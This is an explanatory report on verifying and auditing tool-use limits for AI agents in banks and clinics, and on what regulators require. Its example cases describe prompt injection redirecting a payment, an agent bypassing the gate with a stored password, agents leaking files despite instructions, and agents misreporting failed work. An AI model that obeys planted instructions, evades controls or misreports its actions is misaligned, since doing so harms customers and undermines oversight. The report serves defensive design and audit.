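# Verifying and auditing tool-use limits on AI agents in finance and healthcare

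## What a tool-use constraint is and what verifying it would mean

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out using software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can move money, cancel a booking or change a patient's record, because the firm running it has given it access to the programs that do so. Banks, brokers, insurers and health providers increasingly use agents, and many restrict them to a fixed set of approved actions. This restriction is called a tool-use constraint. Financial and healthcare regulators want evidence that a firm's controls work, but a constraint can work in several senses, and evidence that it works in one sense may not show that it works in another.

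### Two agents and their limits

Take a bank agent that pays invoices for small companies. A customer asks it to settle the March bill from a printing firm. The agent opens the invoice with one tool, looks up earlier payments with another, and then proposes to pay the printer 4,800 dollars:

`pay(account="7731", amount=4800)`

A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, with a tool name (such as `pay`) and arguments (such as the account and the amount). The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks traces against formal rules. The software reads only the trace, which does not include the model's internal reasoning.

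The bank also has a written policy, which is its rules in ordinary language: what the agent may do, when, and with whose approval. One sentence of the policy might tell the agent to pay only parties whom the customer has named or who already appear in the transaction history. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into software rules, used this very rule on a simulated bank. It guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. If somebody has planted a line in the invoice file claiming that the printer has changed banks, the agent may propose a different call:

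`pay(account="9046", amount=4800)`

The rule "block `pay` unless the customer named the account or the history contains it" stops the call to pay account 9046, because the customer never mentioned that account and no earlier payment went there.

The second agent works for a clinic and renews prescriptions. (Both agents are invented, and so is the drug list.) The clinic's policy lets the agent renew three drugs at an unchanged dose for patients who already take them: lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and atorvastatin for cholesterol. Everything else goes to a clinician. A patient writes that he has run out of his painkillers and is leaving for the airport, and the agent proposes:

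`renew(patient="P-204", drug="oxycodone")`

The rule here blocks `renew` unless the drug is on the list. Oxycodone, an opioid, is not on the list, so the call fails no matter how persuasive the message was.

A tool-use constraint, then, is a limit on which tools an agent may call, with which arguments, in what order or under what conditions. Many constraints need only the call itself. Kekatos and colleagues give as typical examples a ceiling on the amount of a transfer and a list of the tools that a given task may use. Constraints on order need the history as well. Here is one of theirs, in a logic that deals with time:

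□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a) )

The square means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every item a", and the diamond means "at some earlier moment". Together, they require that an item be approved before the agent does anything destructive to it. In one recorded run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a confirmation tool and then deleted the entry, and the monitoring program raised no alarm. In another run, the agent exported data with no approval in the record, and a similar rule for exports triggered an alarm.

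A firm can try to enforce a constraint by writing it into the model's instructions and relying on the model to comply. But Yu and colleagues found that, in a simulated airline, 234 of 353 state-changing calls by one such agent broke the policy clauses they checked. Alternatively, the firm can use a gate, which is software outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call by fixed rules. Yu and colleagues' gate takes the tool's name, the arguments and a store of facts, and returns either "allow" or "block", with the rule that caused the block. Facts enter the store only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's claim that a customer has approved a transfer has no effect.

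### Where the gate comes from

The idea is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a study of how to do this safely when one of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

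Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. If the operating system itself is counted as the reference monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

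*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew eight design principles from experience of this sort. Complete mediation, the most relevant to gates, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege means each program and user should operate with the smallest set of powers the job requires. This is a reason for the clinic to give the agent a `renew` tool and no general tool for editing patient records, since an agent without one cannot erase an allergy by mistake. A third principle, fail-safe defaults, favours lists of what is allowed over lists of what is forbidden. If the clinic forgets to put a drug on its approved list, the agent refuses to renew it, a patient complains and somebody corrects the list. With a list of banned drugs, the agent would renew any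 drug the clinic forgot to ban, and perhaps nobody would notice.

Current work on agents openly borrows this design. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) mediates every action on a protected resource, much as Anderson's did, but its policies cover tool calls and messages between agents, whereas the older systems' policies covered machine instructions. Anderson took the list of permissions as given because an outside authority supplied it, based on military classification rules, but a bank has to write its own list from a policy written for human readers.

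### Verification and audit

Verification means showing, before the agent goes into service or while it runs, that a property holds. Audit means an independent check afterwards, from records. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the terms more by purpose than by timing. It defines verification as confirmation, from objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements, and describes an audit as an independent review of records and activities to judge whether controls are adequate and whether the organisation has followed its own policies.

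For the bank, verification might establish that no payment can go to an unknown account. An auditor would pull the traces of the payments made in March and check whether the customer had named each payee. Verification can stop a bad payment, but it covers only properties that someone specified beforehand. The auditor works after the money has gone, but can notice problems that nobody anticipated.

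The same software may check an agent's tool calls either as they happen or afterwards. Kekatos and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings, without a live agent. A bank could apply similar rules to live calls before they execute, or run them each night over the day's traces. The nightly run would contribute to an audit only if someone independent of the system's builders carried it out.

Testing is a weak form of verification. Anderson explained in 1972 that "tiger teams", groups of specialists whose job was to break into a system, could reveal flaws, but if a team failed to break in, the only conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. Similarly, if the bank's gate handles a thousand test invoices without letting a bad payment through, an attacker may still find an untested invoice that works. Ruling out bad payments altogether requires an argument about every possible call.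 Such arguments are feasible only for small mechanisms, which is the reason for Anderson's third requirement.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether good records could replace prevention, an idea they discussed as "compromise recording." They compared it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on it, because a clever intruder can repair the damage and alter the record too.

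### Four claims in one

Somebody who reports that "the constraint works" is making four claims at once:

1. The rules match the written policy.
2. Every action passes through the gate.
3. The gate's decisions follow the rules.
4. The actions that the gate allows are lawful and appropriate.

In the bank, each of these can fail while the other three hold.

**The rules match the written policy.** Suppose the policy lets the agent pay known suppliers up to 5,000 dollars without asking anyone, but an engineer types 500. Every payment still goes through the gate, the gate applies the 500-dollar limit exactly, and nothing improper gets out. But the gate also refuses the printer's legitimate payment of 4,800 dollars. Refusing a legitimate action is called a false block. If the engineer had typed 50,000, the gate would have admitted payments that the policy forbids. Some of those would probably have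 been bad, so an error in that direction tends to make the fourth claim false as well.

Errors of meaning are harder to find than a missing zero. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from a telephone company's policy, which included an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only situation in which anyone should send one. When they replayed the rule over recordings of an agent running without a gate, it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that the agent had completed successfully. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that people who must translate their protection needs into a radically different language will make errors. Omissions are also errors of this kind, and Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in their paper on the agent policy language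 *Agenra*, point out that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

**Every action passes through the gate.** The bank's gate checks calls to `pay`. But the agent also has a tool that runs short programs, which it uses for spreadsheet work, and the machine that runs them stores a password for the payment system. A program that the agent writes can use that password to send 4,800 dollars to account 9046 directly. The rules are right, the gate applies them correctly to every call it receives, and everything it allows is proper, but the stolen payment never reaches it. Security engineers would call this a failure of complete mediation, and it is the same as Anderson's Honeywell problem. *Kairos* (2026), a design that puts the monitor at the computer's input and output channels, identifies this weakness in gates at the tool-call level, which check only the actions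 that an agent declares. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that all relevant sends and writes pass through a point their monitor covers. That is a fair assumption for a proof, but somebody has to establish it separately for each installation.

Some breaches of policy involve no tool call. The clinic's agent could, for example, tell a patient in the chat to double the dose. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) distinguish forbidden actions from omitted steps, such as a skipped identity check. They prove that checks that run only when the agent proposes certain actions are sufficient only if every possible first departure from the procedure occurs at one of those actions. How often this condition holds depends on the policy. By their count, requirements about the order of steps made up 54.0% of a telecom policy but only 4.7% of an airline's and 3.6% of a retailer's.

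**The gate's decisions follow the rules.** Suppose a rule limits payments to 5,000 dollars, but the payment tool counts in cents and the gate compares the bare numbers. The gate then refuses a 60-dollar invoice because it arrives as 6,000. The fault is in the gate's software, since the rule copies the policy faithfully, no payment bypasses the gate, and the few payments that get through are proper. People would notice this bug within a day, but a bug that lets prohibited calls through is harder to notice. In one version of their gate, Yu and colleagues found that a prohibition did nothing when the call lacked the argument it was supposed to check. A rule about the `recipient` field would therefore never fire for a tool that uses a different name for that field, even though the rule would look sensible to anyone reading the rule file.

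Mathematical proof helps most with this claim. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their gate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs, and proved properties of the functions that make the live decisions. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes each call to the core, and they assume that calls arrive one at a time. A bank that processes payments in parallel would also need to show that two calls cannot both spend the same remaining allowance.

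**The actions that the gate allows are lawful and appropriate.** This claim can be false even when everything technical works. If the printer bills the customer for brochures it never delivered, the agent still pays, because the account is known and the amount is under the limit. The payment is a permitted but harmful action, meaning one that satisfies every encoded rule but is still wrong for the customer. Attacks can also lead to such actions. In 288 trials that paired a banking task with a planted instruction, Yu and colleagues' gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 trials the agent sent the money to another payee already in the account's history, which the policy permits.

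The information that the rules rely on can also be wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues note that if an intruder alters the directory where a monitor looks up the correct address, the monitor will follow its lookup rule and approve the wrong address. Their monitor also confirms that a human approval exists, but doesn't test whether the reviewer judged well. At the clinic, a metformin prescription can meet the rules because the drug is on the list and the dose is unchanged, even though the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test.

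Evidence for this last claim is usually called *validation*, which NIST defines as confirmation that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Validation checks whether the specification suits the purpose, whereas verification compares the gate with the specification. For a payment or a prescription, whether the specification is suitable depends on law, on clinical judgement and on facts about the customer or patient that may not appear in the trace.

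Even when all four claims hold, the customer can still be badly served. One of the simulated banking tasks was to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill file. In that task, the rule about known payees blocked both the attacker's payment and the genuine one for the same reason.

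## What financial and health regulators ask firms to show

Regulators rarely ask a firm to prove that an agent's tool calls stay within its policy. The laws that bind banks, brokers and health providers mostly predate AI agents, and many of them specify what records a firm must keep, for how long, and who may inspect them. Since late 2025, financial authorities have also published documents specifically about agents, which cover limits, approvals and testing in far more detail. Almost all of these documents are non-binding advice to firms or guidance for inspectors.

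### Banks in the United States

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their long-standing shared guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a statistical model, such as a credit score, that is wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". This leaves bankers to settle many of their concerns about agents by themselves, as an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, pointed out.

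The agencies also define a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and they exclude software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A gate is usually software of this kind, so the guidance covers neither the bank's invoice agent nor the gate around it. It would, however, cover an ordinary fraud-scoring model that the gate used before releasing a payment.

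Even where it applies, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its bank examiners. The bulletin uses the federal government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and concentrates on generative and agentic systems. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, notes that examiners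 may refer to it during inspections, so banks have a practical reason to know its contents.

The OCC grouped sixteen topics under six headings, which it calls pillars. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains each in a line:

- **Purpose:** what the agent has authority to do.
- **Risk:** what follows if its outputs or actions are wrong.
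- **Control:** the safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.
- **Resilience:** whether the bank can detect, contain and repair a failure while its critical operations continue.
- **Assurance:** the evidence that the controls go on working.

The purpose pillar most closely addresses whether the rules match the written policy. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's commentary that quotes the OCC at length, lists what a bank may document before it deploys a system: what the system is and is not for, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC adds that a bank may state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For the invoice agent, a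 testable boundary would be "may pay only accounts that the customer named or that appear in the transaction history, up to 5,000 dollars", whereas "helps customers with supplier payments" only describes a capability.

In the same part of the framework, the OCC suggests that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the resulting action looks reasonable. This bears on complete mediation. Suppose the invoice agent pays the right printer the right amount, but by running a program that uses the stored password and bypasses the gate. No customer has lost anything, and a review of complaints would find nothing, but an examiner who followed the OCC's suggestion could still record a failure.

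Examiners look more closely at riskier systems. The OCC offers four illustrative tiers, from Tier 1 for the most critical uses, where the AI has significant autonomy and can affect customers or money, to Tier 4 for tools that people control and that touch no customer or financial data. Steptoe lists the seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain the system, and where it came from. Technical sophistication is not a factor. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may carry more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Steptoe concludes that a bank can change an agent's risk by changing its permissions, even if it leaves the model alone. Our bank changed its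 invoice agent's risk this way when it gave the agent a tool for running programs.

The OCC does not set fixed controls for each tier. According to a further analysis in the National Law Review, it points to several controls for agents in general: permissions no wider than the job needs, limits on the rate of actions, automatic cut-offs, kill switches and tested fallback procedures. It also wants human reviewers to have the time, information and authority to refuse an action, because approvals in high volume may not work as a check.

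Under assurance, examiners look for evidence that controls remain effective. The National Law Review analysis mentions adversarial tests, red teams (testers who play the attacker), tests in which one language model grades another's output, and independent challenge and audit. Some highly autonomous or fast-changing uses may call for more frequent audit. Validating an agent once before launch may not be enough, because it can answer the same request differently on different days and a supplier can change the underlying model. Assurance is the part of the framework that best fits the claim that the gate's decisions follow the rules. But the OCC prescribes nothing, so banks have no maximum violation rate to stay under or minimum number of test cases to run.

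The framework also does not require a bank to keep a log of tool calls. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise preserving tool calls, approvals and overrides so that an agent's actions can be reconstructed later. This is sensible advice, and a bank that ignores it will struggle to produce much else that an examiner might request. Steptoe suggests having ready the defined limits on autonomous actions, test results, escalation and override procedures, and incident records.

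A bank that buys its agent from a supplier generally remains accountable for what the agent does, but the supplier may rely on a model from another company with which the bank has no contract. The OCC therefore encourages banks to consider whether they can see what a supplier's agents do and whether the supplier must notify them of material changes. A bank that can't see all of an agent's actions can't show that every action passes through a gate. For state-chartered banks, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a separate framework for state examiners in September 2026.

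### Brokers

FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), addressed agents slightly earlier, in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. The report warns that an agent may act without human approval, exceed the scope and authority its user intended, or create an auditability problem by taking so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent does. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements.

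Rules that predate AI agents still apply to firms that use them. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, whatever technology the firm uses. A broker that let an agent trade in customers' accounts with no effective limits could violate Rule 3110 even if it broke no rule about AI. But the rule lets each firm design its own controls. The SEC's Market Access Rule is a rare exception because it requires brokers to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange.

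The record-keeping rules are more specific. Under SEC Rule 17a-3, a broker must record each customer order, including its terms, account and price, when the firm received and entered it, who entered or accepted it, and whether the firm used its own discretion. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order records and business communications for three years and the main ledgers for six. FINRA Rule 4511 sets a default of six years for FINRA records that have no other retention period.

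Rule 17a-4 also governs the form of electronic records. Since amendments took effect in 2023, a broker can either store records so that nobody can rewrite or erase them, or use a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and the person responsible, so that an inspector can recreate the original. Both options address Saltzer and Schroeder's old objection that an intruder clever enough to do damage may also alter the evidence.

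These rules require firms to keep records of business events. If a broker's agent buys 200 shares for a customer, the firm must record the order, but Rule 17a-3 doesn't require it to note which policy rule allowed the call or what facts the gate relied on. If the gate blocks a purchase, there is no order and there may be nothing to record, although blocked calls are some of the best evidence that a gate works. A broker must also keep communications about its business, which plainly include an agent's chat with a customer. It is debatable whether they include a tool call, which is a message from one piece of software to another, because the SEC wrote the provision with letters and memos between people in mind.

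### International practice and the United Kingdom

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot issue binding rules. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, offers financial firms a "menu" of twelve practices. Its pages on human oversight describe a restricted agent more concretely than any of the other financial texts do.

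According to the draft, firms define the actions an agent may never take and those that need a person's approval. They give each agent its own identifier, so that logs show which agent acted, and give agents and their sub-agents only the permissions a task needs. Where an agent handles transactions, especially with customers' money, the FSB lists human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, audit trails of the agent's transactions, and restrictions on direct access to payment systems, with a person executing the transactions.

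That restriction on access is the closest any of these documents comes to complete mediation. If the invoice agent and its tools had no direct access to the payment system, the program with the stored password could not have sent 4,800 dollars to account 9046. But having a clerk execute every payment is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent, so most banks would presumably do this only for large sums. The FSB allows for this, since it asks firms to scale the practices to the risk.

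The draft is also unusually specific about records. It describes monitoring and documenting an agent's intermediate steps, which may include its reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent judged success. This is partly to catch patterns that no single call would reveal. For example, an agent might read more customer records than its task needs, even though each lookup satisfies every rule in the gate. The FSB would also have the monitoring done by staff who had no part in designing the system, which brings it closer to an audit.

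A supplier's paperwork can't replace this work. The FSB observes that developers' model documentation may explain how they built a model and what it can do, but not how a financial firm can integrate it safely, with suitable constraints. A certificate that a supplier manages AI responsibly is therefore weak evidence that a particular bank's payment limit works.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, with stronger language on agents. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, according to a Reuters report, CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A Greek account of the final text, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), describes testing and continuous monitoring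 in proportion to each use's importance and risk. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

I would be easy to read that change as a matter of wording, but it affects what counts as evidence.

A bank can usually assume that a clerk who handled a hundred invoices properly will handle the next one similarly, but that inference is weaker for an agent. According to the final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A test report written before an agent gained a tool is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves afterward.

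In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write rules for AI. In December 2025, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, cited the speed of the technology as the reason and said that the FCA would intervene in cases of "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025). On 19 October 2026, the FCA published a paper that describes good practice but sets no rules. Firms remain subject to its existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for their areas of the business.

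The Consumer Duty mainly concerns whether the actions a gate allows are appropriate. If a British bank's agent paid for brochures that never arrived, the bank would have to consider whether its service, including the rules encoded in the gate, was giving customers a good outcome. Showing that the payment satisfied every rule would not be a sufficient defence.

### Health records, medical devices and state law

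American health providers have had to log system activity for two decades under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule's audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires providers, health insurers and contractors that handle their patient data to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in any system containing electronic health information. Another provision requires them to review those records regularly.

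The standard does not mention agents, but it applies to the clinic's renewal agent because the agent reads and changes patient records. It is only one sentence long and does not list the events that a log must contain. A clinic could record that somebody opened patient P-204's file without recording what the agent proposed or why the gate refused it. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, and defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. It is not clear that a software agent is either. If the agent logs in with a nurse's account, the log will show that the nurse renewed the prescription.

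In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much more detailed replacement, with real-time monitoring and alerts for suspicious activity. The proposal isn't binding until the department issues a final rule, so clinics still have to satisfy the older sentence.

The HIPAA standard can help test complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes goes through the gate. It covers activity in the system that holds the records, and that system can log a change whether or not the change came through the gate. Suppose the patient database shows 212 renewals by the agent in March and the gate's log shows 209. Either three renewals bypassed the gate or one of the logs is wrong. The clinic can then investigate a discrepancy that it could not have found from the gate's log alone.

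HIPAA protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of health information, but it does not address whether a treatment was right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly addresses this by regulating software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from this regulation, including tools that only give recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The FDA interprets this exclusion in guidance it revised in January 2026.

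An agent that acts by itself is a poor fit for the exclusion, because no professional reviews its recommendation before it takes effect. Congress also excluded administrative software from the definition of a device, so an agent that books appointments or sends bills by itself is still outside the FDA's authority. The renewal agent is harder to classify. It carries out a step in treatment, but renewing a prescription is also part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Utah has an agreement with one company that allows it to automate renewals.

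When software does count as a device, its manufacturer must verify the design and validate it for the intended use, unless the device is exempt. Higher-risk products also need FDA review before sale. A manufacturer that expects to update its software can ask the FDA to authorise a plan in advance that specifies the changes and how they will be tested. These requirements are stricter than anything in the OCC's framework, and they cover whether permitted actions are appropriate, at least for the uses the manufacturer declares.

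States add their own rules, and one in California in effect limits tool use. Since January 2025, the state's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions. An insurer could implement this by blocking any call to `deny` unless a clinician has already made the decision, much like the earlier rule that an item needs approval before deletion. Insurers must also let the state regulator inspect the tool. But a log entry with a clinician's name satisfies the software rule even if the clinician merely clicked a button, so an inspector would need to check more than whether the software rule was met.

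Insurance regulators ask for more documentation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and more than twenty states have issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to maintain a written programme for AI that affects consumers, and may request records of governance, testing and supplier contracts. The bulletin's legal force comes from insurance laws, such as those against unfair trade practices.

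### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union has enacted a logging duty specifically for AI. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation. Providers and the firms that deploy the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

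The Act's logging duty depends on whether a system is high-risk. The list of high-risk systems includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness and AI that prices their life or health insurance. It does not include agents that only pay invoices, so the duty may not apply to our bank's agent, even though that agent can empty an account. A renewal agent could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

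An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, has also postponed the duties. For the listed uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products under existing safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Until the duties apply, a European firm that logs its agent's calls does so for other reasons, which may include financial or data-protection law.

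### How finance and health differ

In one inspection, a bank examiner may ask for an agent's written purpose, permissions, test results and complaints, and so may cover all four claims, even though the framework behind the questions is not binding. In American health care, several authorities divide this work. The department that enforces HIPAA looks at data access and access logs, the FDA looks at the product and its intended use, and the states look at the licensed professional. A clinic could satisfy the HIPAA requirements with complete logs even if its agent renews metformin for patients with failing kidneys.

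SEC rules specify the fields in a broker's order record, so the record connects an action to an account, a time and usually a person. HIPAA lets the provider decide what a log contains. Neither regime requires the firm to keep a complete record linking the customer's or patient's request to the rule the gate applied and the resulting change in the system of record.

| Body and text | Evidence | Legal force | Date | Claims it bears on |
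|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC: model-risk guidance | None for agents | Not enforceable; excludes agents | 17 April 2026 | None |
| OCC: examiner framework | Testable boundaries, inventory, tests, independent review | No new requirements | 4 November 2026 | All four, in part |
| FINRA: annual oversight report | How the firm limits and tracks agents | No new requirements | December 2025 | Rules match the policy; actions are appropriate |
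| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4; FINRA Rule 4511 | Orders, communications and ledgers, in a form that protects the original | Binding | Current storage options since 2023 | None directly; supplies records for checking whether actions were appropriate |
| FSB: sound practices | Approval triggers, restricted access, audit trails | Not binding | Draft 10 June 2026; final 15 October 2026 | All four, in part |
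| FCA: existing regimes and good-practice paper | Good customer outcomes, named accountability | Existing regimes bind; no AI-specific rules | Paper of 19 October 2026 | Actions are appropriate |
| HIPAA audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Mechanisms that record and examine system activity | Binding | In force; replacement proposed January 2025 | Every action passes through the gate, if compared with the gate's log |
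| FDA: device law | Verification, and validation for the intended use | Binding on makers of devices | Guidance on exclusions revised January 2026 | Gate follows the rules; actions are appropriate |
| California SB 1120 | A clinician's decision; a tool open to inspection | Binding on health insurers | January 2025 | Rules match the law; actions are appropriate |
| State insurance regulators: model bulletin | Written AI programme, tests, supplier contracts | Guidance under existing insurance law | December 2023 | Actions are appropriate |
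| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Binding on high-risk systems once applicable | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None directly; supplies records for checking whether actions were appropriate |

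## Choosing where the limit is enforced

A firm can limit an agent's tool calls in at least seven places: the prompt, the model's training, a second model that judges each call, a gate, the credentials the agent uses, the system that receives the call, and a person who approves it. Each has different information when the call arrives and leaves different evidence for an auditor. To compare them, take the bank's invoice agent again, at the point where the planted line about the printer's new bank has led it to propose the bad payment:

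`pay(account="9046", amount=4800)`

### One bad payment, seven places to stop it

The easiest limit to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions that states the rule about known payees. The model has read the request, the invoice and the history, so it has the information it needs to follow this rule, but it has also read the attacker's text. Millstone, Akidau and Pekker (2026), who work for the data software company Redpanda, object in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a prompt relies on the same fallible reasoner to interpret the task and to enforce its own limits. In one experiment in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, an agent explicitly instructed not to leak files sent secret ones to an attacker in all five trials.

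An auditor can read the prompt and see who changed it and when. That proves the bank gave the instruction, but not that the model followed it. Failures are also easy to miss. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline whose booking tools accept any well-formed request. In 78% of the tasks a small model failed, it left the database wrong without triggering any error. The invoice agent could likewise send the money to account 9046 and report that it had paid the printer.

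Training can make a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in documents, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested two fairly resistant models that, with no other defence, still carried out 4.8% and 6.8% of attacks. Another company also usually does the training, before the bank has a policy to apply. Training can teach a model to be wary of changed bank details, but not which accounts a particular customer has paid before. The auditor has little to inspect except test results for one version of the model.

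A second model can read the conversation and decide whether to allow the call. It might recognise a change of bank details as a common sign of fraud even without a rule about it. But it may read the attacker's text too, and its answers can vary. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden calls, which cut successful attacks by 40–44% compared with a policy in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a published checker of this type, it made simulated runs take 74% longer on average. An auditor can read the checker's instructions and measure its error rate on past calls, but can't tell from them what it will decide next.

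The gate blocks the payment because account 9046 isn't a known payee. An auditor can read the rule, run March's calls through the gate again and get the same decisions. But the gate has no information beyond the call and its store of facts, such as whether the printer delivered the brochures. *Kairos* argues more generally that a gate limited to releasing or refusing calls must do so immediately, with incomplete information about what the user wanted, so it will either refuse some legitimate work or release some bad actions. Individual rules also vary a lot in quality. Reddy and colleagues found that one of their four gates was right all 161 times it refused a call, while another was right only 5% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask for each rule's results separately.

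Credentials are the passwords, keys or access tokens that a system accepts as proof that somebody may use it. Many services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that these tokens cover a type of operation, such as making payments, and not a particular payee or amount, so the token that lets the agent pay account 7731 also lets it pay account 9046. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) connects this with the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who doesn't have it. Here, the agent uses the customer's authority to pay on behalf of whoever wrote the planted line.

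Narrower credentials would help, because an agent whose token only allowed it to draft payments couldn't send money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of granting them permanently. Few organisations come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and adds that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job requires. An auditor can compare the permissions the bank granted with those the agent has used, and ask the bank why the agent still has the rest.

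The payment system can also impose limits. A cap of 5,000 dollars wouldn't stop this payment, but a list of registered payees would, because account 9046 isn't on it. These limits can cover every payment, whichever program or employee sends it. Auditors are also familiar with them, and can inspect the settings, the refused payments and the list of people allowed to change the limits. But the payment system has no access to the customer's request, so it can't detect when the agent has chosen the wrong registered payee. A cap on each payment also doesn't limit the total. Surapani and colleagues include limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in this area.

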